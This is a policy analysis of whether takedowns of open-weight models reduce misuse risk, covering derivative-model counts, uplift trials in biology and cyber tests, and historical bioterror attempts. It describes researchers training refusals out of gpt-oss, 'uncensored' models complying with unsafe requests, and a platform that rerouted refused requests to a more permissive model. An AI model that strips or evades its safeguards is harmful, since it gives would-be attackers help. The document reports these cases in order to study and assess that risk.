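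*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and 1,033,781 links in which one model derives directly from another. The 1,916 original models selected for the study, all with licences that restrict harmful uses, had 133,812 descendants within ten generations, or about 70 each. Deleting only the original would therefore leave about 70 descendants online on average.

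Xu and colleagues mainly studied whether licence restrictions survive this copying. Most don't, because each new developer has to restate them by hand. The share of descendants that still display a restriction halves every 1.31 generations, so by the fitted curve only about a fifth display one after three. By the seventh generation, only 9% of the models had enough public information to judge their licence position. Xu and colleagues call the share of restrictions that remain "retention", but it measures paperwork, not how many users keep access.

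The finding still matters for takedowns because a platform that wants to remove a model's whole family needs to know which models belong to it, and a platform acting on the basis of a licence also needs to know which terms apply. The million links come from what developers disclose publicly. Someone who re-uploads a withdrawn model to keep it available has good reason to disclose nothing, so the copies that matter most after a takedown are the most likely to be missing from such a map. A platform can compare the weights themselves, which works well for exact copies and less well for heavily altered ones.

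Sokhansanj looked for models with weakened safeguards on Hugging Face by searching names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", and by 9 September 2025 had found 8,608 repositories of language models under 1,303 accounts. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, though about a tenth of the repositories had no download figure. The repositories are a small part of a platform with over 2 million models, and their combined downloads only slightly exceed the 38.4 million of one popular ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. New repositories appeared fastest in the second half of 2024, and growth had slowed by summer 2025.

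A keyword search includes some models made for harmless role-play and misses any whose makers avoid the usual words. Still, the labels seem to identify models that are more likely to comply with unsafe requests. When Sokhansanj put 50 such requests to 20 of these models, they complied with 80.0% on average, against 19.2% for unmodified models. The requests covered topics such as fraud and disinformation, and complying with them does not show that a model could help with a catastrophic attack.

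Almost anyone who owns a reasonably good computer can afford to run most of these models. More than half of the repositories use a file format designed for consumer hardware, and the most common model size is about 8 billion weights. The most common repository size is 15.8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

The downloads are also concentrated in a few accounts. The 20 busiest served 85.8% of all recorded downloads, and one alone served 21.5%. If Hugging Face closed all 20, it would quickly cut off the source of most downloads. But those accounts hold only 4,647 of the repositories, and the other 3,961 would stay online under more than 1,200 other accounts. Casual users who follow forum links would often find them dead, but someone willing to search for an hour would still find thousands of models. The owners of the closed accounts could also reopen under new names, so even the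 effect on casual users might fade.

An assessor should also check what the platform did before counting anything as removed. It may have hidden the model from search results, required users to request access, disabled the download button or deleted the files. The first two leave the files available to anyone with a link or an approved account. None of these actions deletes the copies on users' machines, where Hugging Face's software keeps downloaded files by default.

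### Switching off a hosted model

Hosted models make a useful comparison because the provider can cut off all access. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models. Claude Fable 5 had gone on general release that week, and Claude Mythos 5 was the more capable system on which Fable 5 was built. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans. By 10:30 that night, the Associated Press was reporting that they were offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

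No customer had the weights, so none had a copy to fall back on or share. In the formula, *h* and *f* were both zero for ordinary customers, however patient they were. A person planning an attack lost access to the model at the same moment as a student writing an essay. The takedown would not have stopped a thief who had already taken the weights, though there is no public evidence of one here, and it would not have removed any useful output that customers had already saved.

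The withdrawal was also easy to reverse. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity to the government. *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company also added a new filter against attempts to exploit the model.

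This matters because the order may have been a mistake. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, its customers lost less than three weeks of access because of the error. With an open-weight model, a government that hesitated for three weeks could not have made up for the delay by acting more firmly afterwards.

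Even complete withdrawal doesn't mean the risk fell to zero, because Anthropic's other models stayed online, and so did everyone else's, including the open-weight ones. Retention measures access to one model, but how much a person loses when that model is withdrawn depends on the alternatives.

### What website blocking can tell us

Nobody has measured how many people give up on a withdrawn model, so the best evidence on friction comes from economists' studies of court orders requiring internet providers to block pirate film and music sites. Blocking resembles a takedown in that the material still exists but is harder to reach. Brett Danaher, Michael Smith, Rahul Telang and Jonathan Hersh followed British internet users through several rounds of blocking between 2012 and 2014, and compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all.

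In 2012, when providers blocked one dominant site, The Pirate Bay, its users went to other pirate sites or used software that hides where a connection comes from, rather than turning to legal services. In 2013 and 2014, when providers blocked many sites at once, use of paid streaming services rose. The lesson carries over fairly directly to models. Removing one page while a dozen mirrors remain will probably achieve little, but removing all the prominent copies together may achieve a good deal even if some survive.

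They also found, surprisingly, that after the 2013 blocks, the heaviest users of the blocked sites increased their use of paid services more than the lightest users did. There are several reasons to doubt that friction would likewise work best on the most motivated attackers. Someone who visited a pirate site twice a year had hardly any behaviour to change, so part of the difference is almost automatic. Heavy users of pirate sites also watch a lot of films, and may do so because it is easy and free. Unlike motivated attackers, they can have a large appetite but little patience for obstacles.

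Piracy also requires continual access. New films come out every week, and a pirate faces the block again for each one, whereas someone who wants a particular model has to get past it only once. Pirates have a good legal substitute in subscriptions, which supply much the same films for a few pounds a month, but no legal service offers help with mass murder. Both differences suggest that a motivated attacker would persist longer than the heaviest pirate, so the studies support the claim about casual users much better than any claim about determined ones.

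No published study appears to measure retention among motivated users of any withdrawn model. Researchers could close part of this gap without involving anyone dangerous. They could choose a harmless model that its developer has withdrawn, recruit people with different skills and budgets, and record how many have a working copy after an hour, a day and a week. This would show how many people of a given ability can regain access if they keep trying, but not how many would keep trying, because a volunteer paid to search for a week doesn't represent someone in a crisis who has only just thought of violence. Court records and interviews with people convicted of planning attacks might help estimate how many would persist, though they over-represent people who were caught.

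Until someone does this work, an assessor should use a range for motivated users and set its upper end close to 100% whenever a working copy is on a major platform. A figure well below that needs specific evidence, such as very few downloads before the removal, repeated unsuccessful searches by skilled people, or hardware costs that those users could not afford.

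## Testing what the model adds for those who still have it

A surviving copy of a model makes its holder more dangerous if it provides uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with using the other means available. Uplift depends on the person as well as the model. A clear explanation of how to grow cells in a dish could save a beginner weeks but would teach a microbiologist nothing.

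### Whose chances the model would raise

Any test of uplift assumes some kind of user, even if the testers never say who. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes that before testing, developers describe the adversary using six attributes, each with four or five levels. The table applies these attributes to a small funded group and a lone novice. The group is Zhang's own example, five criminals who want money. The novice has the lowest level of every attribute except time.

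| Attribute | What it covers | Lone novice | Small funded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill at running and changing AI models | Types requests into an existing app | Builds tools and workflows around a model |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field, without AI | None | Knows the concepts and can follow a protocol |
| Organisation | How many people there are and how they divide the work | One person does everything | Five people with an informal leader |
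| Infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already at hand | Whatever the public can get | Equipment that the group controls |
| Money | Funds for buying whatever is missing | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | How long they pursue the goal, including preparation | One to six months | One day to a week |

The novice needs the model for almost everything, including deciding what to ask, and often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. The group mainly needs it to fill gaps, such as details about a particular target, and can check some answers by trying them. A realistic test for the novice would follow untrained people for months. For the group, Zhang suggests running several linked sessions and using questions that test whether the model speeds up research on a target.

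After a takedown, the group could run its own copy, but the novice would need somebody to host the model or package it as an app.

Zhang's criminals want to be paid within a week, but a group planning a catastrophe would probably be more patient. Nearly all of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, according to research collected by Zhang, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars. In 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, about one in five attackers planned for ten days or less, and 98% had finished within three years. The few attackers with money and patience may still account for much of the tail risk, so an assessor should test for them as well as for those with little money or time.

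Developers rarely describe the adversary this precisely. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve companies. One, the coding company Magic, specifies a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others write only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and several describe no one. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major Chinese developers of open-weight models, have published almost nothing of the kind. If one company tests its model with biology students and another with experienced virologists, both may report low uplift but mean different things by it.

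### Testing the most dangerous version

Safeguards make the published version of an open-weight model a poor guide to its risk. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI researchers trained the refusals away and improved its biology skills, the model scored higher than they estimated human experts would.

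Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the most dangerous version of the model they could, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an adversary with strong technical skills, relevant data and over a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Few people fit that description, but one is enough, because whoever makes the dangerous version can publish it, and a lone novice can then use it without knowing how to train anything.

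Their main method was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs the trainers want. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and soon it almost never refused, with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology, giving it a web browser and material chosen to improve its weakest skill, which was finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They trained another version on 264 hacking challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text.

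They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's hosted model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an adversary might get by bypassing its safeguards, and they also compared the scores with those of human experts.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model, often by a small margin. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four main tests and did worse on the other three. Human experts were still better at debugging protocols. (OpenAI had also reduced the amount of hazardous biology in the training data, with no clear effect on the scores.)

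Hacking practice helped much less. The modified model stayed below o3 on every test and could not complete any of five simulated networks without hints. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws can make that many attempts, but on a live system the failures would probably expose the attacker.

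Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group found that even the modified model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

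OpenAI was judging its own product, but its conclusion about added risk is more convincing because the researchers gave the malicious training only to gpt-oss. This means they probably overstated its lead over the other open-weight models. Their estimate of what gpt-oss can do in absolute terms is less reliable, because they used fairly small training sets and simple tools. They acknowledge that a better-equipped adversary might get more out of the model.

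### Kimi K3 before and after its weights came out

The conclusions about gpt-oss apply to models from August 2025, and open-weight models have since become much better at attacking software. Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, released their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

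One of their tests measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest models did this for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes also used the 32-step simulated network on which AISI had tested GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But ten attempts give only a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. The network was also undefended, and the testers gave the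 model its initial access.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so removing them would add little to these results. Training it specifically to attack might add more. Such training barely helped gpt-oss, but Kimi K3 starts from a higher level. The July assessment covers only the model as Moonshot served it. Moonshot's hosting also limited which of their usual tests the institutes could run. They based their overall estimate of its cyber capability only on the browser test and did not test biology.

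Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence that lets others run the model on their own equipment, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. UK AISI had said it would run the same tests on Kimi K3 as on GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. Those tests would make the comparison with other open-weight models more reliable, but they would not establish how dangerous someone could make the model unless the testers also retrained it.

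Kimi K3's size limits who can use a private copy for now. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Llama 3.1 405B needs eight of those chips. The funded group could rent 35, but the lone novice could not run the model at home.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Language models have become very good at answering biology questions. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Such answers can help novices when the task is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models did better than novices with only the internet, and on some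 tasks better than experts. Across eight sets of tasks, the novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than the internet-only group, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

But a virus has to be made in a laboratory, and the largest test of whether models help novices there found much less benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that catch dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group was taught any biology, and participants had to work out for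 themselves how to do five tasks. The tasks used a harmless virus and together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. People with models did somewhat better at keeping cells alive, the easiest of the central tasks, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of those without. They also tended to get further before failing. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group got through. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, possibly because people learn more from watching someone handle cells than from reading about it.

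So few people finished that Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with a slightly lower success rate or one more than twice as high.

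The interval is wide because the work was much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records, before the results came out. The respondents' forecasts of 12% and 27% were also far too high. Because success was so rare, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the central tasks.

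### What the trial means for tail risk

The trial is good evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into capable virologists within two months. It is much weaker evidence about severe harm, which may need only one unusual person to succeed. Suppose one novice in 200 would finish with a model's help but fail without it. A group of 77 would have about a 68% chance of containing no such person, so the trial would probably not detect the effect. If thousands of novices tried, the model would enable several more to succeed.

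The interval also gives a wide range of risk in the earlier example, in which 100 motivated people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a severe event in a year. If the model multiplied their chances by 0.74, the yearly probability of an event would fall from 1.00% to 0.74%. If it multiplied them by 2.62, the probability would rise to 2.6%. The trial is consistent with both the slight fall and the alarming rise. It also tested separate tasks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped, so applying even a precise ratio to a complete attack would be questionable.

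The trial showed no sign that modest gains on single steps multiply into a much larger gain over a long attack. For the three central tasks together, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, slightly below its figure for a single typical task, though the interval is again wide (0.69 to 2.35).

The participants may have been more capable and more reliable than a disturbed loner, since most were undergraduates, half studied a biological science, and the researchers paid them by the hour. But unlike a motivated attacker, they could work only four hours a day and could not study at home. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Someone who had spent a year learning to use a model well might have done better, although heavier users in the trial did not do noticeably better at keeping cells alive.

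The models are also old. Participants began with systems such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the later weeks. If the general lag of four to six months applies even roughly to biology, open-weight models passed that level some time ago. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. There appear to be no reported results from a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

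A trial of novices provides little evidence about experts either. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift to experts matters more for the worst outcomes and will come first. An expert already has the practical skills and can recognise a wrong answer, so the model only has to help with whatever remains difficult. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a harmless example, CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Experts who want to cause mass death are presumably much rarer than novices who do, so which group poses more risk depends on how often each attempts an attack as well as on uplift.

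Small trials can easily seem more reassuring than they are. Before releasing its model Beam, the company Reflection asked novices to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, some with Beam's help and some with Kimi K3's. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but acknowledges a small sample, an extreme outlier and no statistically significant result. A study that small could easily miss a real difference between the models. Even a large study comparing the two would show only which helps more, and both might help a great deal compared with having no model. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, and these trials should be more informative if enough people take part.

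### Comparing answers with a web search

Laboratory trials take months, so few models will ever go through one. Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, tried a quicker method in a pilot published in July 2026. It put harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. To measure what the models added, it had an AI agent run equivalent web searches to gather what a competent person could have found in a similar time, then graded the difference.

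About a third of the responses gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what a search would return. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. The organisation concludes that "you could find it on the internet" is a poor defence of a model, because a model can collect scattered facts, explain them and keep coaching the user.

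Comparing a model with a search is clearly better than counting refusals, but these numbers combine what a model can do with what it is willing to do. When testers claimed to be researchers instead of stating a wish to cause harm, the share of requests that models complied with rose from 17% to 42%, even though the technical content was the same. The two models in the pilot whose safeguards had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These two are the most relevant to a surviving copy, but a high compliance rate does not mean that the answers were correct or useful.

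Each model gave about 90 responses on average, so producing at least one that was better than a search is an easy standard to meet. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, with one question and one answer each time. Follow-up questions would probably have drawn more information from the models. Nobody tried to carry out the instructions, and the laboratory trial suggests that a person can have excellent answers and still fail. Tech Against Terrorism also campaigns for more testing of this kind, so it would be valuable for an independent group to repeat the pilot.

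### The case that a release adds little

Developers who publish weights often defend the decision in terms of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The most influential account is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They ask assessors to specify a threat, establish how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work against it, and only then look for evidence of what open models add. They applied this method to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not done enough to establish any added risk.

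The argument is strongest in biology. Much of the information a novice would want is already in textbooks, papers and videos, so a model that repeats it may add only convenience. Practical skill is harder to get, because people acquire it by doing the work and often cannot put it into words. Zhang cites historical research that identifies a lack of this knowledge as a binding constraint on biological weapons programmes, as it seems to have been for Aum Shinrikyo. In the laboratory trial, more than nine in ten people failed to complete the central tasks, with or without a model. If a lack of practical skill stops people, better written advice will help few of them, and deleting the model that gives it will protect few potential victims.

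This is a serious objection to claims that any capable open-weight model brings a biological catastrophe close. But it applies only to people who lack practical skill and to harms that require it. Someone with years of laboratory training may need only the written advice that a model supplies. In a cyberattack, the model can do the work itself, as Kimi K3 did when it took over the simulated network. The finding that most novices fail because they lack practical skill also comes from tests of the models available at the time, so it needs retesting as models get better at interpreting photographs of experiments or controlling laboratory equipment.

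### Added compared with what?

Jide Alaga and Michael Chen (2025) argue that the choice of baseline can determine the result of a marginal-risk assessment. For example, Meta's Code World Model, an open-weight model for programming, did no better than other open-weight models on two tests of practical virology and knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but about as well as human experts, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Although it added nothing compared with those other models, it might add a lot compared with a baseline in which a novice has no expert to ask.

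| What testers examined | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Modified gpt-oss (Wallace and colleagues) | Other open-weight models | Slightly ahead in biology overall |
| Modified gpt-oss | The hosted model o3 | Mostly behind in biology, behind in hacking |
| Code World Model (*Preparedness Report*) | Other open-weight models | Level or behind in biology |
| Code World Model | Human experts | About level on two biology tests |
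| Leading mid-2025 models, used by novices (Hong and colleagues) | Internet without language models | 1.42 times the chance of success, interval 0.74 to 2.62 |
| 27 models (Tech Against Terrorism) | Web searches by an AI agent | A third of responses gave more help |

Comparing an open-weight model with a hosted one, as OpenAI did with o3, can miss risk that appears only later. An open-weight model that equals a hosted model today will still be available after the provider withdraws the hosted one. The open release may therefore add considerable risk over several years, even if it adds none on the day it comes out.

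Someone deciding on a takedown also needs to compare the model with what the motivated minority would use if they lost it. If an equally capable model stays on Hugging Face, even a takedown that deleted every copy would achieve little. If the model is well ahead of the next best, each person who loses access may lose a lot. The comparison should use modified versions of both models, since the minority would presumably modify whichever one they had. An assessor also needs to repeat the comparison, because a newer release can make an old model irrelevant.

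But if each release is compared only with the previous ones, a series of small increases can bring the risk to a dangerous level unnoticed. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the risk of a severe event by 5% over the one before. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but together the ten releases raise the risk by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Because nobody can recall the weights, each release becomes a permanent part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn of the same problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

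One remedy is for a developer to compare its model with both the best open-weight model available today and the best one available on a fixed date, such as January 2025. The tenth developer in the example would then have to report an increase of 63% as well as one of 5%. Even if that developer could somehow delete every copy of its model, the risk would fall by less than 5%, because people would go back to using the ninth model.

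## Estimating the harm from rare, severe events

To estimate the harm from severe attacks, we need to know how often people attempt them, how often they succeed, and how many people a successful attack kills. Evidence on all three is thin because few groups have tried to kill large numbers of people with biological weapons, and most of those failed.

### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented attempt is Aum Shinrikyo's. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of them in prison. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, summarises its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

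The cult had ample resources. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its assets at more than $1 billion. The head of its biological programme had trained in veterinary medicine and virology, and another senior member was a doctor.

Aum Shinrikyo made serious attempts to use two biological agents, botulinum toxin and anthrax. In 1990 members drove trucks past two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, spraying a liquid that they hoped contained the toxin. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the police did not notice. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in a residential neighbourhood. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway two years later. The bacteria came from a vaccine strain, and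 no person appears to have been harmed.

Bleek thinks the cult faced more than enough obstacles to make it fail. Better information would have helped with only some of them.

| Obstacle | What happened | What good advice might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a dangerous strain | The cult avoided legitimate suppliers and probably never had one | Little, because members apparently knew their anthrax was a vaccine strain |
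| Growing it | Members used crude home-made equipment, and other microbes contaminated at least some of the product | Something, though the work also takes practice |
| Checking the product | The liquid had no effect on mice, and the cult sprayed it anyway | Little, because the warning was already there |
| Spreading it | The home-made sprayer worked badly | Probably something |
| Sticking to a plan | The leader changed course on a whim, and the cult dismantled its laboratories after some arrests | Nothing |

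Information would probably have helped the cult more with chemical weapons than with biological ones. At the launch of the 2011 study, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult did make sarin, and its attack on the Tokyo subway injured more than 5,500 people (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, 2016). But a nerve agent does not spread from person to person as an epidemic does, which limits the harm that even a skilful attack can do.

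A model could also help a group learn from its mistakes. Aum kept trying after each failure, but mostly without finding out what had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. A test firing apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. A model might have helped Aum fix its biological programme, or it might equally have advised the leaders to abandon biology in 1990 and concentrate on sarin. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to waste the time of groups like his.

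### How often people try

When Bleek wrote, soon after the 2011 study, he knew of only two efforts outside governments to make and spread anthrax or any airborne biological weapon. These were Aum's and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Two efforts in roughly forty years is an average of one every twenty years, but with so few events, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from one every 165 years to one every five or six.

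The success rate is even harder to estimate. Neither effort caused mass death, but two failures in two attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of success as high as 78%. Counting each of Aum's many sprayings as a separate attempt would give a misleadingly tighter figure, because the sprayings were not independent. If the material was harmless, every release would have failed.

The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity* starts its list of biological attacks with the Rajneeshees, a religious group who put salmonella in the salad bars of ten Oregon restaurants in 1984. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Including them gives three attempts and one success, but their success at causing food poisoning doesn't help us estimate anyone's chance of starting an epidemic. The anthrax letters are also an awkward case, because the FBI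 concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory, who would have needed little help from a language model.

The known cases are also a minimum, since nobody outside Aum noticed its 1990 attacks at the time. The rate of attempts may rise above its past level once people believe that the task has become easier. Some who would have dismissed the idea in 1995 might now try it with a model's help, even if that help turned out to be poor.

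### What Anthropic found on its own servers

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It said it knew of no other private company that had disclosed such cases. The users were working scientists, several in state-supported programmes, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them meant harm.

One case began in May, when Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus so that it would spread better and evade the immune system. The proposal looked civilian, but a military institute was to do the work. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

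In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters kept this researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the models gave mostly clerical help. A third user had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on relatives of smallpox in about an hour. The filter let this through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins that might become either medicines or weapons.

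Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* calls all of them potentially concerning, but Anthropic says most were ordinary civilian science.

None of this gives a rate of attempted attacks. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, sees only its own customers, and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. Most also concern governments, which can hire experts and build laboratories whether or not anyone publishes a model. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Andrew Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defence, responded that Russia, China and North Korea still develop prohibited biological weapons and that their researchers should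 not have such models. That is a serious worry, but it is different from the risk of an attack by a lone individual or small cult.

The disclosure is better evidence of the limits of observation. The platform in the chikungunya case automatically sent requests to another company's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days. As CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out, Anthropic could see this much partly because Claude is a hosted model. If nobody reports a similar case involving a downloaded model, we should conclude very little, because nobody would have been in a position to see one.

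### Two attempts at a number

With so few cases to count, researchers have asked experts for probabilities or built models of how an attack would unfold. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Bridget Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models matched a team of top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work.

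The respondents then considered two safeguards together. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their orders, and the strongest AI models would stay proprietary, with protection against attempts to bypass their refusals. With both in place, the median expert's estimate fell to 0.4%, which would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI had added. The second safeguard doesn't apply to someone who holds an open-weight model, so only the screening of DNA orders would remain.

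Most respondents expected models to reach the virologists' level in 2030 or later. When Williams and colleagues had the test run, they found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply a risk of 1.5% a year from then on. But the experts were presumably imagining a model that makes people much better at laboratory work, and novices in the Cambridge laboratory trial got little measurable benefit from o3 and other models of the time. The test score seems to have been a poor proxy for the danger they were asked about.

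Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), published by the AI policy research centre GovAI, examines the risk from lone attackers with a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical subject. If a model raised the share of such graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, he estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Without countermeasures, that would mean about 12,000 additional deaths a year on average, or $100 billion in damage.

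| | Williams and colleagues | Righetti |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker |
| Method | Survey of experts and forecasters | Model of the steps to an attack |
| Yearly probability without the AI capability | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Yearly probability with it | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| With the safeguards considered | 0.4% | No comparable figure |

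The two results are close, but they do not independently confirm each other, because Righetti also worked on the survey and both draw on the same small community of experts and the same few historical cases. Both are also conditional. Righetti assumed the 10-point rise, and the Cambridge trial did not find one.

An average of 12,000 deaths a year, divided by the 0.85 percentage points of added probability, comes to about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. In 99 years out of 100 there would be no such epidemic, so the average does not describe any likely year.

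### Why the average depends on the worst cases

The 1.4 million figure affects the result as much as the probability does, and it is probably harder to estimate. For many harms, past cases are a good guide to the size of the next one. Car crashes differ in severity, but no crash kills a thousand times as many people as the average crash. Deaths from terrorist attacks follow what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a handful of very large attacks account for much of the total.

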